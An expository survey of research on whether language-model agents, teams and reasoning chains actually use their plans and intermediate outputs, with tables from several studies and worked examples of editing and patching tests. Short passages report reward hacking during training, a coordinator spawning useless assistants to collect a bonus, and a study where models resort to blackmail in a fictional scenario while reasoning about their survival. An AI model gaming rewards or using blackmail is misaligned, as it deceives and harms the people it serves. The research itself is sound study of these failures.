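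The rubric does affect the score in that set-up, because the judge answers each check separately and a fixed rule combines the answers. A general impression of the report can change the total only by changing individual answers. The judges were also three Claude 5.5 models, which are much more capable than the judge in the medical study, so the difference between the two results may be due as much to the judges as to the rubrics.

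## Planners, executors and teams of models

Many agents write a plan before they act. A planner breaks the task into steps, and an executor carries them out by calling tools, clicking through web pages or editing files. The plan is the intermediate output, but the executor usually receives the task as well, so it can choose its next action directly from the task, whatever the plan contains.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely executors keep to their plans. The study used three language models and four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports from software projects). Each model wrote a plan, then worked through the task one action at a time with the plan in its context. A rule-based checker matched planned steps to actions.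 A run passed only if every checkable step appeared in the declared order, though extra actions were allowed in between.

Between 12.1% and 67.9% of runs passed, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates and two others, in per cent.

| Benchmark and model | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma-4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
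| ALFWorld, Gemma-4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |

A longer plan has more steps that can go wrong, so its pass rate would be lower even if executors followed every step equally reliably. On Mind2Web, short plans passed 73.3% of the time. If those plans had two or three steps, and each step independently had the same chance of being followed, that chance would be 86% to 90%, and a nine-step plan would pass 25% to 39% of the time. The observed rate for plans of about that length was 10%, so executors seem to drift further from longer plans than this simple calculation predicts.

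The exact percentages are not very reliable. When two people judged 100 ALFWorld runs, they agreed on 71, a kappa of 0.35 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The checker agreed with each person about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. A checker that sometimes misses a completed step will also mark long plans as failed more often, which may explain part of the fall.

### What enforcement adds

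Oota and colleagues then built four executors whose control flow follows the type of plan. A *predefined* executor carries out a fixed list without changing it. A *sequential* executor revises the remaining steps after each result. A *hierarchical* executor splits the task into subgoals and gives them to workers. A *search* executor tries several complete plans, each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best attempt. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4, in per cent:

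| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| Plan given to a general executor | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 |
| Predefined | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Sequential | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| Hierarchical | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Search | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 |
| Three attempts without a plan, judge picks one | 52.6 | 41.0 | 45.2 |

The first two rows show how much the general executor relied on the plan. Removing the plan changed its success rate by no more than four points, so it could evidently plan for itself. This is unsurprising, since the same model had written the plan. The result shows that an executor can do without a plan, but it doesn't show that training caused this, because the planner and executor were not trained together.

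The best executor raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Breaking up the task and trying alternatives seem to matter more than following the plan closely. The predefined executor, which enforces its plan most strictly, gained little on SWE-bench and lost ten points on WebArena. The hierarchical executor fixed the most bugs on SWE-bench, even though it completed on average only 16% of its planned units within the step limit.

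Extra attempts don't explain the ALFWorld result either. Search ran about three plans per ALFWorld task, but three attempts without a plan, followed by the same judge, reached only 52.6%. On SWE-bench, those three attempts did slightly better than search. The headline gains also come from the best of the four executors, identified from the results. When DeepSeek-V4 chose the type of plan for each task, success was 72.1% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on SWE-bench. Its choices worked no better than assigning the same mix of types to tasks at random.

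A judge model rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, but the ratings hardly correlated with whether runs succeeded (at most 0.18 in either direction). DeepSeek-V4's plans for the general executor averaged 2.84, while those for the much more successful search executor averaged 2.53. Most ratings were close to the maximum, though, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

Leaving a plan can also be sensible. In one run, the task was to heat a tomato and put it in the bin. The model had listed two possible routes, one starting at the fridge and the other at the countertop. It opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato from there, as a person would after finding no tomato in the fridge. The executor then opened, closed and examined the microwave many times without going to the bin, which is harder to justify. Checking the order of steps doesn't show whether there was a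 good reason to leave the plan.

### Ignored steps can still matter

People often write the plan that an agent follows. Agents that repair software typically receive a standard plan, which is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of one such agent, SWE-agent, with four models and eight versions of the plan.

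They score compliance as

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

where $PPC$ is the share of planned phases that occur, $POC$ is the share that first occur in the right relative order, and $PPF$ falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has completed two of the four phases, in the right order. It scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an overall compliance of 0.63.

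GPT-5 mini usually skipped the planned step of reproducing the bug, while Devstral-small kept the planned phases in order but added others. Without a plan, the agents fixed fewer bugs and fell back on workflows that Liu and colleagues attribute to the models' training. These workflows overlapped with the standard plan to varying degrees. This looks like partial absorption, in which a model that has learned from many repairs supplies much of the plan itself, but the researchers didn't observe the training.

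The plan still influenced the result. Removing a phase from the instructions lowered success even for agents that usually ignored that phase, and a poor plan did more harm than no plan. So an executor may need a plan less than its designer assumes and still be misled by a bad one, just as a reader that knows the answer can be misled by a false passage. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved success. Compliance was also higher in successful runs, but this is weaker evidence that it helps, because easy bugs may make both more likely.

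### A planner that did the reasoner's work

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a planning agent and a reasoning agent that learned together. They started from an existing system, ReMA, in which the planning agent breaks down a mathematics problem and monitors progress, and the reasoning agent does the calculations. The agents take turns until the planning agent declares the problem finished. Both are the same network with different instructions, and both can see the problem. Training used a version of GRPO that credits every turn based only on the final answer.

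One problem asked how many ways there are to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The word has seven letters, with two Es and two Ls, so the answer is

$$\frac{7!}{2!\,2!} = 1260$$

The planner did the whole calculation in its first message but overlooked the second E and got 2520. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply. The planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent then gave 2520 as the answer.

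To measure such behaviour, Zhang and colleagues suppress attention, the mechanism through which a language model uses earlier text. They compute the model's predictions for the next message twice, once normally and once with attention to the current message blocked throughout the network. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions is the current message's influence. Suppose the model normally gives one word a 90% probability and another 10%, and blocking the message makes them equally likely. The divergence is then

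$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

The divergence is zero if blocking the message changes nothing, as with most blanks. It measures reliance on the message, not correctness. The planner's calculation for ELLIPSE was wrong but presumably had a great deal of influence.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy barely registered the change on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

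| Configuration | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained agents | 75.0 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 |
| Trained with ReMA, with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Fourth configuration, apparently the corrected method | 78.4 |

The paper does not name the fourth configuration where it gives this score, but the configuration is almost certainly Dr. MAMR, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, which scores 78.6 in their main comparison. The first two rows differ by three problems out of 500. Across seven benchmarks, ReMA training even raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 50.2% to 52.0%.

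Here the work moved upstream, from the reasoning agent to the planner. If the planner handed over to the reasoning agent only once, this would be the reverse of absorption, as when a retriever returns the finished answer instead of a passage. But the agents take turns, so the planner also receives the reasoning agent's results. This makes the planner a downstream component with direct access to the problem, and it has absorbed the work it was meant to delegate. Work can therefore collect at either end of a pipeline, and a designer who checks only whether the planner is idle would miss an idle reasoning agent.

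### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the idle reasoner to a detail of the training objective. To keep long exchanges from dominating, the objective divides each exchange's contribution by its number of turns $T$, where a turn is one message from each agent. If $Z_t$ is the push that turn $t$ would otherwise receive, the actual push is

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}$$

Suppose two exchanges start the same way and earn the same reward, but one has two turns and the other has four. Suppose also that the push on each turn, before any division, is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

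| Length of exchange | Push on each turn, right answer | Push on each turn, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two turns | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Four turns | +0.25 | −0.25 |

When both exchanges end in the right answer, training encourages each turn of the shorter one twice as strongly. In general, by the theorem, the shorter exchange gets the larger push unless the push on the longer one, before division by length, is larger by a factor of at least the ratio of their lengths, which is two here. In the first 20 steps of training, exchanges with blank or copied replies had fewer turns. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dividing by length rewards laziness.

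That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which covers only the size of the push, not its direction. They write that training penalises a shorter exchange less when the answer is wrong, but their formula gives the opposite, as the last column shows. Suppose GRPO samples four short exchanges and four long ones, and half of each are right. The short ones get two pushes of +0.5 and two of −0.5, which cancel, and the pushes on the long ones cancel too. So the division creates no preference for short exchanges here, but it could amplify an existing one, for example if long exchanges go wrong more often early in training.

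There is also a simpler cause. As in the toy pipeline, the training objective doesn't depend on which component did the work, so a planner that solves the problem in its first message gets the full reward.

### Credit for influence

Dr. MAMR removes the division and adds two rewards. The larger change is to pay each message for its influence on the next one. If the next message has probability $p_{\text{full}}$ with the current message in view and $p_{\text{mask}}$ with it hidden, the natural measure is

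$$\ln p_{\text{full}} - \ln p_{\text{mask}}$$

If hiding a message lowers the probability of the next one from 0.4 to 0.1, its influence is ln 0.4 − ln 0.1, or about 1.39. The formula in the paper subtracts in the other order, which would penalise influential messages. This is presumably a slip, since the surrounding argument is for encouraging influence. Because a single exchange gives a noisy estimate, the method averages the influence of messages with nearly the same meaning across many attempts.

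The other reward is for restarts. In longer exchanges, the reasoning agent can get stuck on its earlier mistakes, so the method lets it discard its previous replies and start again. A restart earns 1 if hiding those replies makes a right final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and −1 in the opposite cases.

With these changes, both agents' influence grew during training. Removing any one of them from the 7-billion-parameter system lowered its scores:

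| Version | AIME24 (%) | AMC23 (%) | Gaokao2023en (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Division by turns kept | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so its first two rows differ by two problems. The drops on OlympiadBench are more convincing and suggest that the division does some harm in practice, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

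An influence reward can reinforce misleading messages, because they can be just as influential as helpful ones. Guo and colleagues found the same weakness when they rewarded search agents for relying on evidence. Dr. MAMR gives influence a weight of only 0.1 and keeps the reward for the final answer, which should limit this problem.

Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring each turn with a process reward model. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, and they blame reward hacking. But their formula adds the score to the ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old model's, instead of to the advantage. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about whether step scores could keep both agents working. ReMA without step scores also collapsed, but later, after about 150 steps, when its score was no longer good enough to hide that the reasoner was idle.

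### The older lazy-agent problem

Researchers knew of idle teammates before language models worked in teams. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents that shared one reward in small maze worlds. When a single controller learned to direct both, one agent often became active and the other "lazy". They illustrate the cause with football. If one player scores from 30% of shots and a teammate from 10%, the team scores fewer goals on average when the weaker player shoots. Training therefore discourages that player from shooting, and the player never gets the practice needed to improve.

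Their remedy was to write the team's expected reward as a sum, with one term for each agent:

$$Q \approx \sum_i \tilde{Q}_i(h^i, a^i)$$

Each term depends only on what that agent has observed ($h^i$) and its action ($a^i$), so an agent's estimate of its own contribution is less affected by its teammates' actions. Sunehag and colleagues also had the agents share one set of weights, which helps because agents with the same weights behave alike in the same situation. Sharing weights helps less once each agent receives a role label. ReMA's agents share all their weights, but their different instructions were enough to let one become idle.

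*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists the lazy agent among the recurring failures of language-model teams. It also lists a related failure: a coordinating model that earns a bonus for running assistants in parallel may start assistants that do nothing useful. Like the bonuses for tool calls, this bonus rewards the appearance of a division of labour.

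### One model with the same budget

A team of models is worth using only if it outperforms a single model with the same resources. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares the two on questions that require several linked facts. The single model and the team have the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the tokens in the chain of thought, and the team divides that limit among its members. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers solve them in order, and a final component combines the results. In the debate team, two models answer and criticise each other. The role team includes a fact-finder and a sceptic.

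The table gives average accuracy in per cent over two question sets and four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families.

| Thinking-token cap | One model | Sequential team | Debate | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

With a cap of 100 tokens, neither the single model nor the teams could reason much, and the teams may have gained from the messages their members exchanged. At caps of 1,000 tokens or more, the single model did better, although the debate and role-based teams nearly caught up at the highest cap. The single model often used fewer tokens than the cap allowed. On one question set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about half as much reasoning alone as it did in the sequential team.

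Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality. Let $C$ be everything the single model can see, $M$ the messages a team computes from it, and $Y$ the right answer. Then

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

The messages $M$ can't contain more information about the answer than the material $C$ they came from. Anyone with $C$ could write the same messages and make the same decision from them, so the best possible use of $C$ is at least as good as the best possible use of $M$. This argument is sound, but it applies only to ideal predictors. A real model often has all the information it needs and still fails to work out what follows from it.

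An analysis of errors shows more directly that information is lost as it passes between models. Of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone correctly answered 124 that the sequential team got wrong. In 23 of these, the right answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The team correctly answered 72 questions that the single model got wrong.

Teams became more competitive when the input was damaged. With 30% of the words replaced at random, the single Qwen3 model was still ahead, but with 70% replaced, the sequential team did clearly better. When irrelevant sentences were added instead, the single model stayed ahead. Dividing the work seems to help most when one model can't reliably use its input.

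None of these teams had trained together, so the comparison can't show absorption, but it does indicate where to expect it. If one model can do the whole task within the same budget, any member that sees the question can answer it directly, and a shared final reward gives it little reason to leave work to the others. The mathematics problems that Zhang and colleagues used fit this description. A single 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 55.1% over their seven benchmarks, above the ReMA team's 52.0%. Dr. MAMR reached 58.4%, which suggests that a team can outperform a single model once both members contribute. But that comparison did not control for the amount of generated text, so some of Dr. MAMR's advantage may come from extra computation.

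## Testing whether an intermediate output is used

The general executor that Oota and colleagues tested could work without a plan, but it may still have used a plan when it had one. Finding out whether an executor uses a plan therefore requires a different test from finding out whether it needs one.

| Test | Procedure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against labels | Compare the intermediate output with what a person says it should be, as module-wise faithfulness does | Whether the upstream component does its job | Whether the final answer depends on it |
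| Remove | Delete the intermediate output, or block access to it, as attention suppression does | Whether the downstream component copes without it | Whether it uses the output when it is there |
| Replace | Insert the intermediate output from another case | Whether the answer depends on anything specific to this case | Whether stated content or a hidden code matters |
| Edit | Change one fact so that a different, known answer follows | Whether the answer follows the stated content | Whether the downstream component could do the job alone |
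| Run the downstream component alone | Give it only the original input, as in paired tool-free testing | How much the direct route can do | Whether the component takes that route when it has a choice |

Removing an intermediate output differs from running the downstream component alone. If a reader has always received passages, its accuracy may fall when they are replaced with a blank because the blank is unfamiliar input. Running the reader alone means giving it a prompt, and perhaps some training, suited to answering from the question alone.

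Editing gives the most specific evidence because we can predict the particular new answer it should produce. If someone changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the passage and the reader's answer changes in the same way, the passage almost certainly caused the new answer. If the answer changes to "Paris" instead, the edit has only disturbed the reader.

### A checklist grader

Suppose a language model grades exam answers by marking each of eight checklist items with a tick or a cross, and the grade should equal the number of ticks. An engineer takes 200 graded answers, changes one tick to a cross in each, and asks the model for the grade again with the student's answer still visible. The grade should fall by exactly one. As a control, the engineer rewords an item without changing its tick, which should leave the grade the same. The counts below, for two graders, are invented.

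| Invented counts | A, tick changed | A, item reworded | B, tick changed | B, item reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade falls by exactly one | 90 | 10 | 40 | 36 |
| Grade stays the same | 80 | 170 | 110 | 116 |
| Grade changes in another way | 30 | 20 | 50 | 48 |

For grader A, the predicted change follows 45% of the real edits and 5% of the meaningless ones:

$$\frac{90}{200} - \frac{10}{200} = 0.40$$

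So about 40% of A's grades followed the tick. For grader B the rates are 20% and 18%, and chance could easily produce that difference with 200 answers. B is erratic, and without the control an engineer would have concluded that it follows its checklist a fifth of the time.

A's grade stayed the same in 80 cases. It may have graded those answers directly, or it may have miscounted the ticks. To find out which, the engineer hides the student's answer and changes a tick again. If the grade now falls by one in 190 of 200 cases, A can count ticks reliably, and it ignored the checklist earlier because it also had the answer as input.

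### Editing checklists, queries and program traces

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models by editing their intermediate outputs. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate output into the final answer, so each edit implies one correct new answer.

| Task | Intermediate output | Edit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem: grade a chemistry answer | Checklist of 6 to 8 items | Flip items | 1,233 |
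| AVeriTeC: check a claim | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 questions | Flip answers | 178 |
| TabFact: check a statement against a table | A formal query | Change a column or operator | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval: predict a program's output | Values of the variables, line by line | Change a value | 788 |

The models came from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families and had 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Each wrote an intermediate output and an answer. The researchers then edited the intermediate output, adding an error if it was correct and fixing it if it was wrong. The model received the original input again, with the edited version as the start of its own reply, and only had to add the final answer. In one case, Qwen 3 8B had ticked seven items about the ionisation of silicon and given a grade of 7. When the researchers unticked one item, the model gave a grade of 6.

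An answer is consistent if it is what the fixed rule gives for the intermediate output. These are averages over the twelve models, in per cent:

| Task | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after it | Consistent both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| AVeriTeC | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| TabFact | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| CRUXEval | 46 | 30 | 23 |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns of figures, which is 18 to 24 points on three of the tasks. They conclude that these structures serve as context that influences a model's answer but are not a stable basis for it.

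That gap is a poor measure of reliance because random errors also produce it. A grader that relied entirely on its checklist but randomly miscounted 37% of the time would be consistent in 63% of cases before the edit and 63% after it, but in only 40% both before and after. Its gap would be 23 points, more than the 18 observed on RiceChem. Comparing the first two columns avoids this problem. Consistency fell by about 15 points on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval and by only 5 on RiceChem, and it rose on TabFact.

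The clearest sign of a direct route is in the Qwen models' results on CRUXEval:

| Qwen 3 parameters (billions) | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 32 | 235 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent before the edit (%) | 26 | 48 | 55 | 54 | 66 | 74 |
| Consistent after it (%) | 26 | 22 | 35 | 27 | 27 | 17 |

The larger models were better at predicting what a program does, and they mostly kept to that prediction when the edited trace contradicted it. Size alone doesn't explain this, because among the Llama models, consistency with the edited trace rose with size, from 24% to 47%.

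Somov and colleagues also ran eleven of the models without any intermediate output. On AVeriTeC, these models were right 82% of the time without a checklist and 61% with one, so skipping the intended step improved accuracy. On RiceChem, they were right 27% of the time with or without a checklist.

Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Corrections apply only to cases where the model had made a mistake, and it is probably weak at solving those cases directly too. Without this difference, corrections should have had the higher rate, because a model that ignores the structure and solves the problem itself would also pass the correction test.

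### Prompts, tools and training

Telling the models to trust the edited structure over everything else had mixed effects. On AVeriTeC, the share of cases that were consistent both times rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen 3 32B but fell from 31% to 21% for the 8B version. The 235B model's accuracy fell to zero. Since there were only two possible verdicts, this suggests that the model stopped giving answers in the required format.

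In another experiment, eight models passed the structure to a program that applied the fixed rule. The gap then fell below three points in most cases, although two small models still often failed to copy the checklist correctly. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to models struggling to apply the rule, and the CRUXEval gap to models bypassing the trace. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the program both does the calculation and prevents the model from answering directly from the original input. Hiding that input, as with grader A, would separate them.

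Using the program to close the direct route lowered average accuracy from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval and from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC. Many of the intermediate outputs were wrong, and the models had been compensating for the errors.

Training on pairs of responses, one that followed an edit to the checklist and one that ignored it, worked better than prompting. On RiceChem, the share of cases in which Qwen 3 8B's answer was consistent with the checklist both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 73%. On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and consistency before the edit from 72% to 93%, but the model became no more responsive to a changed checklist. Its consistency both before and after the edit fell slightly, from 31% to 29%.

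### Editing hidden states

*Activation patching* changes a language model's internal state instead of its text, because the model can read and react to an edit in the text. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A researcher runs the model on two versions of a problem, copies some hidden states from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue.

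Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this test on chains of two to six lookups among made-up names. Suppose the prompt says that Blick's guide is Tarn, Tarn's friend is Osk and Velp's friend is Runo. Asked for the friend of Blick's guide, the model writes "Tarn" as its first step and answers "Osk". In a second version, Blick's guide is Velp, so its first step is "Velp". The step is *load-bearing* if copying the hidden states for "Velp" over those for "Tarn" in the first version changes the answer to "Runo".

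Qwen3-4B solved 224 of 250 problems in the required format, which allowed 851 patches:

| Intervention | Answer changed to the predicted one (%) |
|---|---|
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2 |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83 |
| Patch the step at layer 8 of 36 | 76.9 |
| Patch the same states into a random position | 11.3 |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0 |

Most written steps therefore affected the answer. Patching had no effect from layer 20 onwards, by which point the relevant information had apparently reached the rest of the network.

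Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates reliance. In a matched comparison, text editing and patching differed by 11.4 points overall, by 20.2 with two lookups, and by 6.6 with six. But text editing also scored higher than the patch to the underlying fact, which they treat as the upper limit for patching, so part of the difference may come from a limitation of patching. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still read it.

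The smaller Qwen3-1.7B had load-bearing steps in 54.8% of cases overall, and the rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. Its steps may have become decorative on longer chains, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suggest. But a weak model is also more likely to make a mistake in the remaining lookups after a patch, and it then misses the predicted answer even if it used the step.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, got nearly the opposite result for Qwen3-4B. They replaced the hidden states of the reasoning with states from a run without reasoning, and measured the drop $\Delta_r$ in the log-probability of a reference answer. They then did the same to an equal number of random tokens outside the reasoning, which gave a drop $\Delta_c$. Apart from safeguards against very small drops, their index for each layer is

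$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_r - \Delta_c)}{\Delta_r + \Delta_c}$$

Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5. On yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge, the average over layers was 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0065 for phi-4. It was 0.0820 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which is much smaller than phi-4 and trained specifically for reasoning.

The tasks probably explain much of the contrast. A model may already know the answer to a general question, but it can't already know who the friend of an invented person's guide is. The index can also be zero even when the reasoning mattered a great deal, for example if patching the reasoning has an effect of 2 and patching other tokens, including the question, has an effect of 3. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low value need not mean the model bypassed its reasoning, since other tokens may have copied the relevant information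 at an earlier layer.

### Answers in the hidden states

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched single hidden states from a run with written reasoning into a run that had to answer immediately. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of school mathematics problems when answering immediately and 84.6% with written reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch produced the right answer, often even when the written reasoning had reached a wrong one.

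The researchers tried every token of the reasoning at every other layer, so "at least one" can mean one success among thousands of patches per problem. Individual patches succeeded 18% to 33% of the time, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the states that had worked with random numbers, 20.7% of those patches still gave the right answer.

Many successful patches seem to have prompted the model to reason again rather than given it a finished answer. Patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when the model went on to write a full solution and 10.8% when it gave only an answer. States from early in the reasoning also worked better than later ones. The successes are therefore only weak evidence that the model had formed its answer before writing the steps.

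Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, sorted each question's hidden states by whether they recovered the right answer. They subtracted half the average of the failures from the average of the successes, then rotated the last hidden state of the immediate-answer run to point in the resulting direction. Llama's average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%. Written reasoning reached 69% and took about ten times as much text.

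But the sorting uses the correct answers. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes", the successful states are those that make the model output "yes", so the direction may contain little besides the answer. Averaging the directions over a whole task removed the gain, which fits this explanation. The result shows that a short route to the answer exists, but it doesn't show that the model uses that route when it writes out its reasoning.

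### Edits a model would not have written

An unfamiliar edit may have little effect because the model treats it as out of place. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern to models' reasoning in a fictional scenario where they sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other runs changed the rate of blackmail only slightly. The researchers also had the model continue its own reasoning many times from the same point and selected continuations with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

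An edit can also affect the output simply because it is unfamiliar. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that a change of style, without any error, can keep a model from recovering. A meaningless edit is therefore a fair control only if it is about as unusual as the edit being tested.

A related problem with removal is that the model may write the deleted idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea no longer appeared anywhere. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after a few attempts and hardly affected the decision, while statements of a plan were harder to eliminate and had more effect on it.

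### Errors that are easy to spot

A downstream component may rely on an intermediate output and still reject an obvious mistake in it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. In 55% to 78% of school mathematics problems, the reasoning carried the error through to a wrong conclusion, but the model still gave the right final answer. This also happened when the researchers hid the question, so the models weren't just solving the problem again.

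The models' own errors were much less likely to disappear in this way. At most 1.9% of unedited runs had wrong reasoning followed by a right answer, but that figure counts all problems, most of which had no error to recover from. When the reasoning was wrong, the models still reached the right answer roughly 7% to 11% of the time.

This is still far below the rate for planted errors, so testing with planted errors can underestimate reliance. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because models make their own mistakes mainly on problems they find hard, while the researchers planted errors in easy problems too.

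### Backup computation

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, a later layer often increased its contribution and partly compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink, the model should continue with "Mary". Three small components, called attention heads, help produce that name. Removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

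These backups may not switch on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength $\lambda$ of a component's signal gradually, with 1 as normal and 0 as absent. They found that the contribution of a later unit followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. In an invented example, the main component contributes $3\lambda$ and a later unit contributes $0.5 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is 1 normally and 0 without the signal. The total is 2.5 normally and 0.5 without the signal, so removal lowers the total by 2, although the main component supplied 3. The later unit was already offsetting part of the main component's contribution, and removing the signal ended that offset.

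A small effect from removing a component doesn't prove that the component was unused, because something else may have substituted for it. Tests on a pipeline should therefore remove the likely substitutes too. For example, an engineer who deletes a retrieved passage should also delete the agent's notes about it.

### Averages over different cases

Grader A followed its checklist in about 40% of cases, but that average could combine two very different rates. Suppose 100 of the 200 student answers were clearly good or clearly bad, and 100 were borderline. The grade might have fallen by one in 5 of the clear cases and 85 of the borderline ones.

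Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found such a mixture in the reasoning of Gemma 2 9B. They changed one step in a correct solution, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

| Questions | Ignored the change (%) | Corrected it openly (%) | Reached a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
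| Hard reasoning tasks | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| All together | 45.3 | 26.9 | 27.8 |

The model relied on its written steps more when the task was harder for it. Differences in the edits don't fully explain this, because the same kind of numerical edit led to a wrong answer 16 times as often on a hard arithmetic task as on school mathematics.

The division between ignoring and correcting is much less certain. A language model judged these cases, and changing its instructions moved the share classed as ignoring from 4% to 89%. The last column didn't depend on those instructions, but it may overstate how much the model relies on the intermediate output in hard tasks, where any disturbance can spoil a solution the model only just managed. However, the continuations that went wrong did reuse more words from the edit, which is some evidence against that explanation.

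Steps within a single solution also differ in how much they affect the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that more than 30% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote on a set of mathematics problems had almost no effect on its answer. Deleting the least influential half of the steps largely preserved performance across the models tested.

### Absorption or unreliability

No single test identifies absorption, but several together can. An absorbed role, a poor upstream component and an erratic downstream component give different combinations of results:

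| Test | Absorption | Poor upstream component | Erratic downstream component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the whole pipeline | High | Low | Low |
| Downstream component alone | About as accurate as the pipeline | Low | Low |
| Real edit compared with meaningless edit | Both rarely change the answer | Only the real edit often changes it | Both often change the answer |
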